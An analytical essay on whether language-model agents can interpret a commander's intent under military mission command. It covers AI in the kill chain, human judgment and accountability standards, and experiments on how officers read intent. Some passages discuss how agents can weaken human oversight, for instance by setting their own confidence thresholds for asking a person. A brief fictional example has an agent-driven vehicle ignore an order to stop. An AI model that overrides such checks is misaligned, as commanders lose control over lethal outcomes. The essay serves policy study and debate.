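Since none of these measures is complete, he sorts tasks by what happens when they go wrong. The Australian Defence Force grades consequences on five levels, from insignificant to catastrophic, and he counts only the lowest two as low stakes. For tasks at those two levels, the army could use language models to summarise and translate documents, search internal databases, do office work and help screen for prompt injection. Agents could also separate important incoming information from unimportant information.

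He would not let agents operate a user's computer, communicate with one another or connect directly to command-and-control systems. They could issue orders only in simulations or tightly controlled tests, and a person would have to approve any output that might lead to action in the outside world. These rules would exclude most of what Nichols and Hepworth and colleagues want, and would prevent the fictional evacuation vehicle from leaving.

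The line between low and high stakes is harder to draw than Freestone's list suggests. He accepts that an agent sorting information may miss something important and treats this as a limited harm, but in an intelligence unit the missed item could be a warning of an attack. If an agent's summary keeps the task but drops the reason for it, the officer who reads it no longer has the intent. Freestone says errors in these jobs have relatively minor consequences "at least in terms of their first-order effects", but military staffs produce documents mainly for the decisions and actions that follow.

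Some armed forces have already gone further than he recommends. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, reports that the United States used a commercial AI model on classified networks during the January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, and calls this the first confirmed use of a large language model in a kinetic operation. This doesn't show that using the model was wise, and Freestone is advising on what an army should do. But an Australian force that followed his advice might fight beside an ally that had not followed it.

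One part of his advice makes his diagnosis harder to test. He says that a model able to go on learning from its users could pick up their tacit assumptions, much as people do with close allies, and would misunderstand them less. Yet he tells the army to avoid such models until matching safety measures exist, to freeze models when it deploys them, and to restrict even what they remember within a session until auditing improves. One of his reasons is that a model can rapidly lose old skills as it learns new ones. These restrictions do little harm in office work, but an army that followed them would withhold the context without which agents are unfit for command, and it would never find out how much they could learn.

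### Bunker's seven principles

Robert Bunker, whose four "yes and no" answers Hepworth and colleagues changed to yes, reached a similarly cautious view in 2020. His argument concerned armed robots and did not rely on the nature of language. He held that mission command is only for people commanding people. According to the abstract reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), machines feel neither fear nor camaraderie and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. His publisher, AUSA, adds that he wanted a "full-on review" of how AI would operate under the doctrine.

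Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, explains Bunker's reasons principle by principle. Machines can meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance, because a program can perform a task well and calculate the likely outcomes without emotion. They cannot meet that of mutual trust, which is emotional and grows out of shared experience. They can share an understanding of a situation's logic but not of its moral side. They can follow intent, carry out mission orders and show disciplined initiative only where the problem is clearly defined in mathematical terms. Machines had beaten people at chess, go and poker, but Bunker thought that they fell well behind as situations became more complex, and that people could find inventive ways out even when they had lost according to game theory.

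The argument from well-defined problems is weaker now that language models work on loosely worded tasks that nobody has defined mathematically. How well they handle an intent is an empirical question. Bunker's argument about trust holds up better because it doesn't depend on how capable the machine is.

He was arguably too generous about risk. A machine can calculate a risk, but someone else usually bears it. The evacuation vehicle's detour put the casualty's life at risk. When an officer accepts a risk for her soldiers, part of what accepting it means is knowing that she may have to write to their families.

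His answers on trust and initiative are also hard to reconcile. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, holds that initiative requires trust between commander and subordinate, so if machines can't take part in trust, it is unclear how they can show even partial initiative. The two answers may be compatible if machines can act on their own without that trust. Junior officers hesitate to do so unless they believe that their commander will forgive an honest mistake, but a machine that doesn't fear punishment doesn't need that reassurance. The commander still needs a reason to rely on the machine, and Hepworth and colleagues think that confidence based on its record and on testing is enough.

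Freestone argues that people are believable partly because they would feel guilty about lying and others would punish them for it. Nobody can court-martial an agent, so he would keep agents out of the rank structure altogether.

### What a longer briefing could supply

These objections conflate three things that an agent may lack: general knowledge of the world and of war, knowledge of the particular unit and commander, and a stake in what happens. An agent could have the first without the second, or the first two without the third. Suppose a supply officer tells an agent to get fuel to B Company before first light so that the company can move at six.

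Some of what the officer leaves out is general knowledge. Refuelling a company takes time, so a tanker that arrives at five minutes to six is late, and a convoy close to the enemy shouldn't drive with its headlights on. The wish to avoid casualties is general knowledge too. The case against agents is weakest here, because language models are trained on a great deal of published doctrine and military history and can apply it to an order without anyone programming the connection. Their training will include less about secret or very recent tactics, and they may mix up the doctrines of different armies, but a longer briefing or extra training could correct much of that.

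Reading doctrine may not be enough to make anyone good at applying it. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that officers acquire judgment through years of using doctrine to make decisions, and that a language model has no such experience. This is a fair reason to doubt an agent's judgment. But commanders value an officer's experience largely for the decisions it leads to, and an army can examine an agent's decisions in exercises as it does an officer's.

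Other gaps concern the unit. Perhaps B Company always asks for more fuel than it needs, "first light" at this headquarters means an hour before sunrise, and the colonel has promised a village on the route that no convoy will pass through at night. Published history doesn't contain these facts. A briefing could include the first two if someone has noticed them, and the unit's standing procedures and past orders would help. The promise may exist only in the colonel's memory, and though he would mention it if asked, the agent would need some reason to ask.

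A back-brief might remind the colonel of what he left out, depending on how the agent words it. He may well approve if the agent reports that the convoy will take a certain numbered road, but he will probably remember if it reports that six tankers will drive through the village at three in the morning. Armies could train agents to describe a plan's likely effects instead of repeating the order. This seems more practical than lengthening the briefing, since the colonel can't include what doesn't come to mind when he writes it.

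Shared experience could teach an agent some of the rest. An article on The Cove proposes "Niner+", an agent built for a single battlegroup commander and trained alongside that person on the way to command. It would have seen the commander make many decisions before it had to interpret an order. But a record of everything the unit takes for granted would be very useful to an enemy who stole it. And if the commander were killed, the agent would be trained to work with the wrong person, and the deputy would have little time to retrain it. Human staff officers also have to adjust to a new commander, but they have usually worked with the deputy already.

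An agent also lacks a stake in the outcome, which no briefing can supply. A lieutenant who takes fuel forward may have friends in B Company and will have to face them if the company runs out, so she might wake someone up to check a doubtful point. Telling an agent that lives depend on the fuel informs it about the stakes, but the agent still loses nothing if the delivery fails.

How much an agent's lack of a stake matters depends on how a stake affects people. If it only makes them careful, training an agent to check doubtful points could have the same effect, and testers could measure whether it did. Stakes also sometimes make people behave worse, as when an officer worried about promotion hides a mistake. But when the lieutenant reports after the plan has collapsed, her stake gives the commander a reason to believe that she did her best, even in a situation nobody rehearsed. With an agent,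 the commander has only its record, which is least informative when the situation is new. If the agent has misread the intent, the commander must answer for an interpretation he may never have seen.

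## The case that delegating interpretation removes human judgment

Even if agents improved enough to remove every doubt about their understanding, a commander might still have to answer for decisions that no person made. Davidovic argues that when armed forces give language-model agents certain jobs in lethal operations, human judgment stops having much effect on what happens. Her argument applies even if the agents do those jobs well. She expects them to be faster than people and probably better at some of the choices, and she thinks the abilities that make them useful are the same ones that push people out of the decisions.

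Davidovic's main case is data fusion, the combining of reports from many sources into one picture of the battlefield. Anduril, a US defence company, sells a system called Lattice that does this, recommends actions and passes orders to drones and weapons. She knows of no public evidence that Lattice has a language model at its centre, so she imagines a version that does. Engineers had to program older systems in advance to look for specific things, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. With a language model, a commander could say halfway through an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and ask which. The agent might find a little blue in the footage from three cameras, matching the hostage's clothes.

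Davidovic limits her conclusion to agents used for this kind of work and for battle management. She accepts that other agents may remain compatible with human control.

### Four decisions that pass to the agent

One of the four features Davidovic attributes to these agents is initiative, which includes deciding when to ask a person for help. A conventional system consults its operator at points fixed by its designers, such as when its confidence drops below a threshold. An agent might remember that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle last time, and so proceed with less confidence or send another drone to look. Either way, the agent decides how confident it must be before it identifies something as a target.

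She adds that even if programmers write explicit rules about when to ask, a language model will interpret them. That isn't true of every rule, because engineers can put one in ordinary code outside the model, so that no target reaches a gun crew until an officer has entered a key. But if the rule applies only when confidence is below a set level, and the agent produces the confidence figure, the agent still strongly influences when anyone is asked.

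Delegating interpretation lets the agent decide what the evidence means. Suppose a drone films four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted request for fuel implies a different number of trucks. Older software might average the figures or discard one. An agent might conclude, as a human analyst might, that the mismatch is itself a sign of something. A commander can ask the analyst why she thought so. Davidovic argues that using a language model, whose output varies partly by chance, makes the reasons for a conclusion harder to recover and responsibility much harder to assign.

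Agents are also goal-directed, so they break a broad aim into smaller ones and decide which comes first. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself the tasks of watching the area, identifying threats and planning interceptions, then reorder them when a new aircraft appears on radar. Davidovic says that in doing so the agent reworks the commander's intent. This feature is the closest to mission command, because a commander who gives a purpose and leaves the method open is asking subordinates to set and order their own tasks.

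The last feature is dynamic memory, which lets an agent store past observations and decisions and use them later. An agent might mark a grid square as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because new radar data resembles a pattern that preceded an ambush. The agent may therefore treat two situations differently even though they look identical to the officer. The officer may be unable to tell whether the agent used relevant information from memory or made a mistake.

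Davidovic describes this as a transfer of authority. She defines normative authority as the right and power to make choices with moral and legal weight, and epistemic authority as the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices. Her definitions suggest something slightly worse than a transfer, because software can form a belief about a truck, in a loose sense, but it is doubtful that it can have an obligation to get the belief right. If it can't, the obligation either stays with people who no longer form the beliefs or belongs to nobody.

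### A minimum test for human judgment

Davidovic writes that people want human judgment in the kill chain for the sake of safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions. She proposes that, to serve any of these purposes, human judgment must at least be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. She uses "explanation" in the everyday sense of the factors people would mention first if asked why things turned out as they did.

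The test requires a judgment that both explains the strike and justifies it. An officer who orders a strike out of revenge has made a judgment that explains it but doesn't justify it. A lawyer who reviews the strike the next day may find a good justification, but her judgment did not help cause it.

Davidovic thinks that data-fusion agents fail the test because the picture of the battlefield largely explains why a force hits one target and not another. If an agent assembled that picture, the officer who approved the strike is part of the explanation mainly because she accepted the picture. It isn't enough that she could have stopped the strike, or that it would not have happened without her.

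The test is clearest in extreme cases. An officer who approves forty targets in an hour has probably contributed little to the explanation of any of them. An officer who spends twenty minutes on the imagery and rejects two of three proposed targets seems to be a large part of why the force struck the third. Davidovic concedes that philosophers and lawyers dispute what counts as an adequate explanation or justification, but her claim that these agents cannot pass the test requires the careful officer to fail it as well as the hurried one.

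A critic might say that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent, and international negotiators increasingly accept that judgment before deployment can count. Davidovic agrees that no person has to decide every step. But once an agent has divided up a goal, reordered the parts and drawn on its memory, she thinks neither the developers' intent nor the commander's can sufficiently explain the result. How far this is true depends on how much freedom the agent has. A commander who confines an agent to one valley, one type of vehicle and the next two hours has already decided a good deal about what it can do.

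Another objection is that people could supervise the agents as they work. Davidovic takes it seriously, but she thinks agents process too much, too fast, for anyone to follow without another AI system to interpret their activity. The supervisor would then judge whether the agents were performing as expected rather than whether a truck is a target, and that judgment calls for different training. Davidovic leaves open whether such supervision could be enough.

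The most familiar objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic replies with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the main cause of the mistake is the officer's choice of what to include and omit.

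The story is persuasive about final approval, and it supports Annett and Giordano's complaint that approval comes too late. But every large organisation works this way. A general whose intelligence staff receives six hundred reports may see six. Generals were deciding on evidence selected by others long before language models existed, so if that removes human judgment, the loss did not begin with language models.

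### Human subordinates also interpret

Mission command makes this difficulty more acute because it deliberately leaves interpretation to subordinates. Suppose a colonel orders his battalion to keep a market town calm during an election. A captain decides that this means guarding the polling stations, and a lieutenant keeps her soldiers round the corner so they don't frighten voters. A sergeant talks to the driver of an unmarked van and lets it through. The colonel's intent does little to explain why the van got through. If the problem with agents is that an outcome may be far removed from the commander's intent, as Davidovic's reply about developers suggests, then mission command has the same problem.

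Her test gives her a better reply than the one about distance, because it requires human judgment but not necessarily the commander's. The captain, the lieutenant and the sergeant each made a judgment, and an inquiry could call all three and ask for their reasons. The more the colonel delegates, the more people use their judgment. If he gives the same order to a network of agents, he is about as far from the van as before, but the agents may make the same choices with no people in between.

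Agents don't always replace human analysts, because much of the data from drones and satellites would otherwise go unread. An agent's interpretation of that data could still determine whom the force attacks, so a strike based on it might also fail Davidovic's test. But the loss of human judgment is harder to identify when no one would have examined the data anyway.

Whether it matters that the interpreter is human depends on why people want human judgment. If the reason is safety, an agent that tells ambulances from troop carriers more reliably than tired analysts do is an improvement. If the reason is responsibility, a more accurate agent would lead to fewer inquiries, but those inquiries would have no person to question about the interpretation. A third reason is dignity. On one view, the least soldiers owe the people they kill is that another person considered whether to do it, and greater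 accuracy would not meet that obligation.

Coherent judgment and human judgment are therefore separate goals. An intelligence officer might confirm that a radio mast carries enemy traffic, a lawyer that it is a lawful target, and an artillery officer that the shells will land clear of nearby houses. All three could be right without knowing that the mast also carries the broadcasts telling civilians which roads are safe. Humans would then have made every judgment without anyone assessing the strike as a whole. A single agent with all the information might have spared the mast, and its decisions might fit together very well, but no person would have made them.

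Giving every agent the same intent might make their decisions more coherent, but it would not make them human decisions. A force that wants both coherence and human judgment needs at least one person who sees enough of the operation to judge it as a whole.

### Who answers for what an agent does

Nichols accepts much of the break that Davidovic describes. He says that when agents pass tasks down to other agents, answerability does not pass down with them. A commander can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails, but an agent has "no guilty mind to hold" in law. He therefore holds the commander answerable even for tasks that no human wrote, so that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming their agents. He regards a named commander and an auditable record as preconditions for holding anyone accountable.

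This rule is usable, and it gives officers a strong reason not to field agents they don't understand. But it settles who takes the blame, not whether anyone exercised judgment, because a force could apply it to any outcome, including one that no person considered. Davidovic cites a 2019 paper by Madeleine Elish on "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A commander with a thousand agents could easily end up in that position.

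Whether Nichols's rule is fair depends on what the commander could have known. An officer who skipped the tests deserves blame when an agent attacks the wrong convoy. If the officer followed every procedure and the agent still misread the evidence, punishing him would mainly discourage careful people from taking the job, but excusing him would leave nobody accountable for the deaths.

Hepworth and colleagues report that Australian doctrine divides command into five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Under their proposal of meaningful human command, a commander could keep the first three while machines made more and more of the decisions. A commander could also leave more and more decisions to human subordinates, but those subordinates have some responsibility of their own.

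A force could instead hold the whole unit accountable, since engineers, testers and lawyers also shape what an agent does. This fits the facts better when the fault lies in a test someone ran months earlier. But if the whole unit shares the blame, no individual may be held responsible. It would help to divide the duties in writing before a mission, so that the certifying officer answers for the tests, the lawyer for the legal limits and the commander for using the agent in that place at that time. Nichols's pilot units already include all three posts. Even so, each person would answer for only part of the preparation, and the agent might make a decision in the field that none of their mistakes caused.

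### What the official standards require

Most governments that discuss these systems agree that people must exercise judgment somewhere, but they describe that judgment differently. A UN group of governmental experts has spent years negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and they present their own proposal as in line with this change. The change only partly supports their proposal, because the new phrase lets the amount of control vary but still includes the word "control".

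In the December 2025 draft, which Davidovic quotes, the experts connect human judgment to compliance with international law, including the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions in attack. They therefore treat judgment mainly as a means of complying with the law. If an agent could be shown to comply as reliably as a person, a government might argue that very little human judgment was needed in its context.

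The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain sets a more demanding standard in its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*. Davidovic quotes its account of human moral agency as the capacity to make "contextual, evaluative judgments about 'right and wrong'" while keeping responsibility for the resulting actions. On this account, the same person makes the judgments and is responsible for what follows. Nichols would let agents do much of the judging and hold the commander responsible for it, so his arrangement would not obviously meet this standard.

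The main American standard is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to make sure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The weapon must also complete its attack within limits on time, area and other factors, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

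"Intentions" here are closer to limits than to a commander's intent. A weapon could stay within its assigned time and area and still defeat the purpose of the mission. The instruction to stop or ask also conflicts with disciplined initiative. The fictional evacuation vehicle drove on through the dead zone instead of stopping or asking, although the directive would not have applied to it because it exempts unarmed platforms.

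The directive's other exemptions matter more. It does not apply to cyberspace capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover much of what Nichols's units would do first. It may also not cover Davidovic's main case, if the department classes a data-fusion agent as decision support and a person still fires the weapon. The UN draft has a similar gap because it concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Davidovic is right that using these agents can defeat the purpose of the standards, but it would not necessarily breach them. The commission's report is broader because it covers the whole life of military AI systems.

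Dynamic memory also complicates the approval of autonomous weapons. New weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, and a modified version needs new approval if its algorithms or intended missions differ substantially. That procedure works when an engineer makes the change, but an agent may also change in an important way because of what it remembers from last week, without anyone having modified it.

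In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days. Nichols took the phrase "respect the chain of command" from this memorandum, but its definitions count against his reading. It defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which suggests that AI systems are meant to serve the chain and not be part of it.

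The memorandum never mentions human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is a weaker requirement. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, says the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command. The memorandum's opening section praises an unbroken chain of accountability, but the clause that makes commanders accountable concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't specify who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

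A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or reduce human judgment over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and warned that people routinely confuse "agentic warfare" with several established categories of weapon. The effect on agents depends largely on whether the revised directive keeps the requirement of human judgment and whether it covers software that prepares targets but doesn't fire at them.

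Congress may write its own version of the requirement for human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition, and describes how the Senate's draft defence bill would supply one. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to ensure that people exercise judgment, whereas the directive tells designers to make it possible. In mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass the bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

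The records would help an inquiry find out why an agent chose a target, but the agent, not a person, would still have made the choice. Davidovic doubts that people can supervise the agents in real time.

### A ban, or less reliance on human judgment

Davidovic sees two ways forward. One is for governments to ban language-model agents from data fusion and battle management, but she sets this aside as unrealistic because industry and armed forces already use such agents for similar work. She still thinks it is worth asking whether governments would ban them in an ideal world, since the answer might affect how governments regulate the agents now.

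Her alternative is to stop relying on human judgment where it can't be effective. She calls nominal involvement "window dressing" and worries that it distracts governments from measures that would reduce the danger. She wants them to develop new ways to test agents, including deliberate attacks by friendly testers and trials with the people who will work alongside the agents. She also wants them to require guardrails and control software with some parts that no language model interprets. Where people keep a role, she would have governments limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on whether the aim is safety, responsibility, dignity or stable institutions.

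This advice is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that armed forces cannot justifiably use these agents for the foreseeable future. If justified use requires human judgment, better testing can't make up for its absence. On the most charitable reading, she is advising governments that will use the agents whether or not they should. Even then, a department in a hurry could accept her criticism of human oversight and neglect the harder work she wants in its place.

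That work needs staff and money. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. The draft Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

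## How well people convey and read a commander's intent

Officers do not reliably know what their commander wants and act on it when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, report an experiment in which US Army company commanders matched their battalion commander's intent only about a third of the time. Supporters and critics of agents both tend to assume more reliability than this when they compare agents with officers.

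### An experiment in four battalions

Four active-duty battalions took part, each with its commander and four company commanders. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and, with his staff, wrote his own order, including a statement of intent. His company commanders then wrote their orders and briefed them back to him.

An investigator read all these orders and invented two unforeseen events for each battalion. In one, something blocked a company from completing its task, though the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly well and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods judged that the intent statement gave enough guidance in both cases. Each battalion commander explained how he expected his subordinates to respond. The company commanders talked through their decisions on video, and their battalion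 commander watched the recordings and judged whether each decision matched his intent.

The 16 company commanders made 32 decisions, and their battalion commanders accepted 17 of them (53%). Shattuck and Woods then excluded six of the 17. In three, the company commander had stayed where he was, as his battalion commander wished, but only because he had misread his information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of the 32 decisions.

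Excluding the lucky guesses is reasonable, because an officer who is right by accident will probably be wrong next time. Excluding the other three decisions is harder to justify. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, points out in Stouffer and Farley's collection of research papers, *Command Intent* (2008), that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a decision matched their own solution. Mission command requires only that a decision fall within the intent, and several different decisions might do so. Counting those three raises the rate to 44%, and some of the 15 that the battalion commanders rejected might also have been acceptable.

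The sample is small too. Even if the 32 decisions were independent, a 34% result would be compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 52%. The investigator also chose situations in which the orders had stopped working, so officers may well understand most ordinary orders.

The recordings are probably more useful than the percentage. Company commanders who matched the intent first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the written intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent at all. One planned a move he had no time to complete, a few refused to decide without more information, and some stuck to their assigned task after an event nearby had put the larger aim at risk. Many of these failures came from not consulting the intent or not applying tactics, rather than from misunderstanding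 the intent. Engineers could easily make an agent reread the intent before each decision, but that wouldn't ensure it drew the right conclusion.

Stewart also reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In a multinational headquarters exercise, participants marked statements about what their commander wanted as true or false. They got 70% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Participants from countries where English is not the main language did worse but were no less confident. In an Australian experiment, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another about how to respond to an event, but not with their superior. Agreement among subordinates is therefore weak evidence that any of them has understood the commander, and the same would be true of agents.

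### What a commander leaves unsaid

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, offer a theory of why so much depends on what the commander never states. They define command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action. As Bryant and two colleagues explain in Stouffer and Farley's collection, Pigeau and McCann divide intent into an explicit part and a much larger implicit one. The explicit part is whatever the commander writes or says, including answers to questions. The implicit part is the expectations, beliefs and knowledge that people use to interpret those words. Common intent is whatever explicit and implicit intent the people working on an operation share.

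Pigeau and McCann draw a commander's intent as a pyramid, with explicit intent at the tip and widening layers of personal, military and cultural expectations beneath it. Suppose a colonel tells a lieutenant to hold a crossroads until another unit relieves her. He also expects things of her that he doesn't mention. She may know from working with him that he wants to hear bad news at once. She knows from her training how her army defends a crossroads, and from her upbringing that she shouldn't put a machine gun in the school beside it.

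A commander can share explicit intent in a meeting. Officers acquire implicit intent much more slowly, through education and training, by watching how others behave, by voicing their own beliefs and by gradually adopting those of the people around them.

The theory is plausible, but researchers have tested little of it. Bryant and colleagues find no evidence that the layers have the relative influence the pyramid gives them, and the layers are hard to separate because armies grow out of national cultures. They also warn of a circular argument in which common intent explains good command and good command is taken as proof of common intent. When they wrote, nobody had an established way to measure common intent. Researchers have had trouble measuring how much implicit intent officers share, which is awkward for Freestone's case against agents because it relies heavily on implicit intent.

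In *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control*, Pigeau and McCann assume that "only humans command" and define command as the creative expression of human will. No experiment with agents could prove them wrong, because their definition excludes machines. But an agent can be a poor candidate for command and still be able to carry out someone else's intent, which is the ability the experiments tried to measure.

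Some of what commanders omit would be easy to write down. According to Stewart, the psychologist Gary Klein studied 35 US Army intent statements and found "anti-goals", meaning outcomes the commander does not want, in only five. Australian officers rated anti-goals the least important of eight possible features. When researchers asked 103 British personnel what a statement should include, none of the categories drawn from their answers was equivalent to anti-goals.

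Officers may leave anti-goals out because their colleagues already know what to avoid. In the multinational exercise, the groups closest to the commander in the organisation did best, mainly because they were better at recognising the false statements. Stewart suggests that knowing what a commander doesn't want may depend more on implicit intent than knowing what he does want. If so, an agent given the usual kind of statement is missing the part it would find hardest to infer, and adding a few lines on unacceptable outcomes would be an easy improvement.

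Commanders also put too much guidance of the wrong kind in their intent statements. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that US Army observers saw company commanders write such long guidance under the heading of intent that it was hard to distinguish from the plan. Shattuck and Woods found a similar problem in the battalions they studied. The part of the statement about method often prescribed a specific path, which is little use once something unforeseen blocks it.

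### Balaclava and Spicheren

At Balaclava on 25 October 1854, Lord Raglan, the British commander in the Crimea, saw from high ground Russian troops who appeared to be removing guns they had captured that morning. He had already told his cavalry to recover the line of heights where the guns stood if it got the chance. He now sent a written order, carried by Captain Louis Nolan, for the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns".

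Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, was in the valley and could not see the captured guns. When he asked which guns Raglan meant, by most accounts Nolan waved towards the far end of the valley, where there was a Russian battery. Lord Cardigan, whose Light Brigade was to lead, objected that there were Russian guns in front of him and on both sides. Lucan replied that they had no choice. About 670 men charged, and the Russians killed or wounded more than a third of them. Nolan died almost at once, so nobody could ask him what he had meant.

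Raglan's order did give a purpose, to stop the enemy carrying away the guns, but "the front" and "the guns" were clear only from where he stood. Nobody was carrying away the battery at the end of the valley, which gave Lucan a reason to doubt his reading. But the order was marked for immediate action, and he went ahead. An agent might have noticed the mismatch if it had known where all the guns were. With only Lucan's view of the field, it would have had to ask and wait for an answer.

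General Karl von Steinmetz made the opposite mistake in August 1870, at the start of the Franco-Prussian War. Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the Prussian campaign, hoped to keep the main French force near the river Saar until his Second Army could attack it from the front and Steinmetz's First Army could strike its flank. Steinmetz instead pushed south across the Second Army's line of advance. On 6 August one of his divisional commanders, Georg von Kameke, believed the French were retreating and attacked them on the heights at Spicheren. Other units, including some from the Second Army, marched towards the sound of the guns. The French withdrew that evening, but the Prussians had lost nearly 5,000 men and Moltke could no longer fight a larger battle on the Saar.

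Everyone involved was trying to beat the French, and the units that came to Kameke's aid did what their army had taught them to do. Steinmetz either did not understand or ignored how his army's movements fitted with those of its neighbour. Moltke may have told him too little about the plan. Yet Moltke later wrote that the demands of strategy fall silent in the face of a tactical victory. A commander who judges initiative by its result may approve an action he would have forbidden the day before, which is a problem for any experiment in which the commander scores the answers.

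Woods and two other colleagues had earlier found both kinds of error among operators of nuclear power plants. Some operators followed the rules by rote after circumstances had changed, as Lucan arguably did, and others adapted without the knowledge they needed, as Steinmetz did. A force that punishes one error may well get more of the other, and engineers could have the same problem when they train an agent to be more obedient or to take more initiative.

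### What the human record implies for agents

The experiments weaken Freestone's and Bunker's cases where they compare agents with people. An agent that misreads an intent half the time is not obviously worse than a company commander in a situation his orders did not foresee. But the experiments also give little support to Nichols or to Hepworth and colleagues. The company commanders belonged to the same army as their superiors, received a written intent and briefed their plans back, and many still chose differently from their superiors. If a written intent often fails between people with so much in common, it is unlikely to be a dependable remedy for agents by itself.

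Agents might also need a better record than officers to be equally safe because, as Nichols concedes, copies of one model can all fail at once. If four company commanders each have a 50% chance of misreading an intent and their mistakes are independent, all four will misread it one time in 16. If four copies of one model each have the same 50% chance but always make the same mistake, all four will misread it half the time. The Australian experiment suggests that real officers' mistakes are not fully independent, but officers probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do.

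Of the ways people correct misunderstandings of intent, the back-brief is the easiest to use with an agent, but the experiment shows a limit to it. The company commanders briefed their plans back before the unforeseen events, and a back-brief on a plan doesn't reveal what someone will do when the plan fails. Shattuck and Woods suggest testing subordinates' understanding with hypothetical situations. An agent could answer a hundred such questions in a few minutes, but the commander would not have time to read all the answers. A staff officer could pick out the answers that differed between repeated runs or that proposed something drastic. This would miss any mistake that was the same in every run and did not look drastic.

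Rehearsals go further by showing each subordinate what the others will do. A rehearsal might have shown Steinmetz that he would block the Second Army's roads. Agents could rehearse together overnight in simulation. As with Devitt's rehearsals, though, an omission in the order may go unnoticed unless the commander is watching.

Long acquaintance with the commander is the most doubtful remedy. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on mission command lists deep personal relationships as a key attribute of successful commanders. Yet the company commanders in the experiment had worked for their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did not appear to do better, though with 16 officers a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. In another exercise that Stewart reviews, members of a headquarters rated their colleagues' actions as more consistent with the commander's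 intent as the weeks passed, but these were their own impressions. An agent could study years of a commander's decisions in an afternoon, but it is unclear how much that would help, and a new version of the model might interpret the same record differently.

### A fair comparison of officers and agents

To find out whether agents are good enough, researchers could repeat the battalion experiment with officers and agents responding to the same orders and unforeseen events. Before seeing any response, the commander would write down which actions he would accept, which he would reject and why. The researchers would then put all the responses into the same format, so that the commander and several independent judges could not tell which came from agents. The judges would also record how much harm each mistake would do, and whether each correct decision was based on a correct reading of the intent.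 Some events should require the subordinate to stop and ask, because otherwise the experiment would favor bold subordinates.

Some of the officers should come from the commander's own unit and some from elsewhere. Some of the agents would receive only the order, and others would also get the unit's procedures and a record of the commander's past decisions. If agents did as well as the outsiders but worse than the commander's own officers, the gap would probably be due to knowledge of the unit, and comparing the two groups of agents would show how much of that knowledge the force could supply in writing.

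The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. Researchers would need about 170 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 35% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. With six events per officer, each group would need nearly 30 officers, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another.

Some officers and agents should also receive the order without the statement of intent. Shattuck and Woods had no such group, so their results can't show how much the statement helped the officers whose choices matched it. Those officers referred to the intent more often, but they may have been better officers who would have chosen well without it. If removing the statement made no difference to either the officers or the agents, improving its wording would be a poor use of a commander's time.

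## Whether current agents keep to a purpose when instructions run out

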